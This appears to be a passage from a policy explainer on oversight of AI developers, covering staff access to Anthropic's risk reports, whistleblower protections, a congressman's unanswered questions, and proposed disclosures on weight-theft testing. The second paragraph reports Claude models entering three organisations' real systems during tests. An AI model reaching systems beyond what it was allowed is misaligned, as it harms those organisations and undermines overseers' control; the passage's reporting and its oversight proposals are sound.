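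Employees can check some of what the public can't see. Anthropic used to promise its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Limiting access reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that a public statement is misleading. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and California protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

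A letter from a member of Congress doesn't compel a developer to answer. After Claude models entered three organisations' real systems during tests, Representative Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, and whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Casar's follow-up letter lists both among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

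Without helping an attacker, a developer could publish which kinds of attackers it tries to stop, when an outside team last tried to steal a dummy checkpoint, whether that team succeeded, and whether the test included partners' data centres. It could also promise to report any theft of weights to a government agency within days, even if no one has been hurt.
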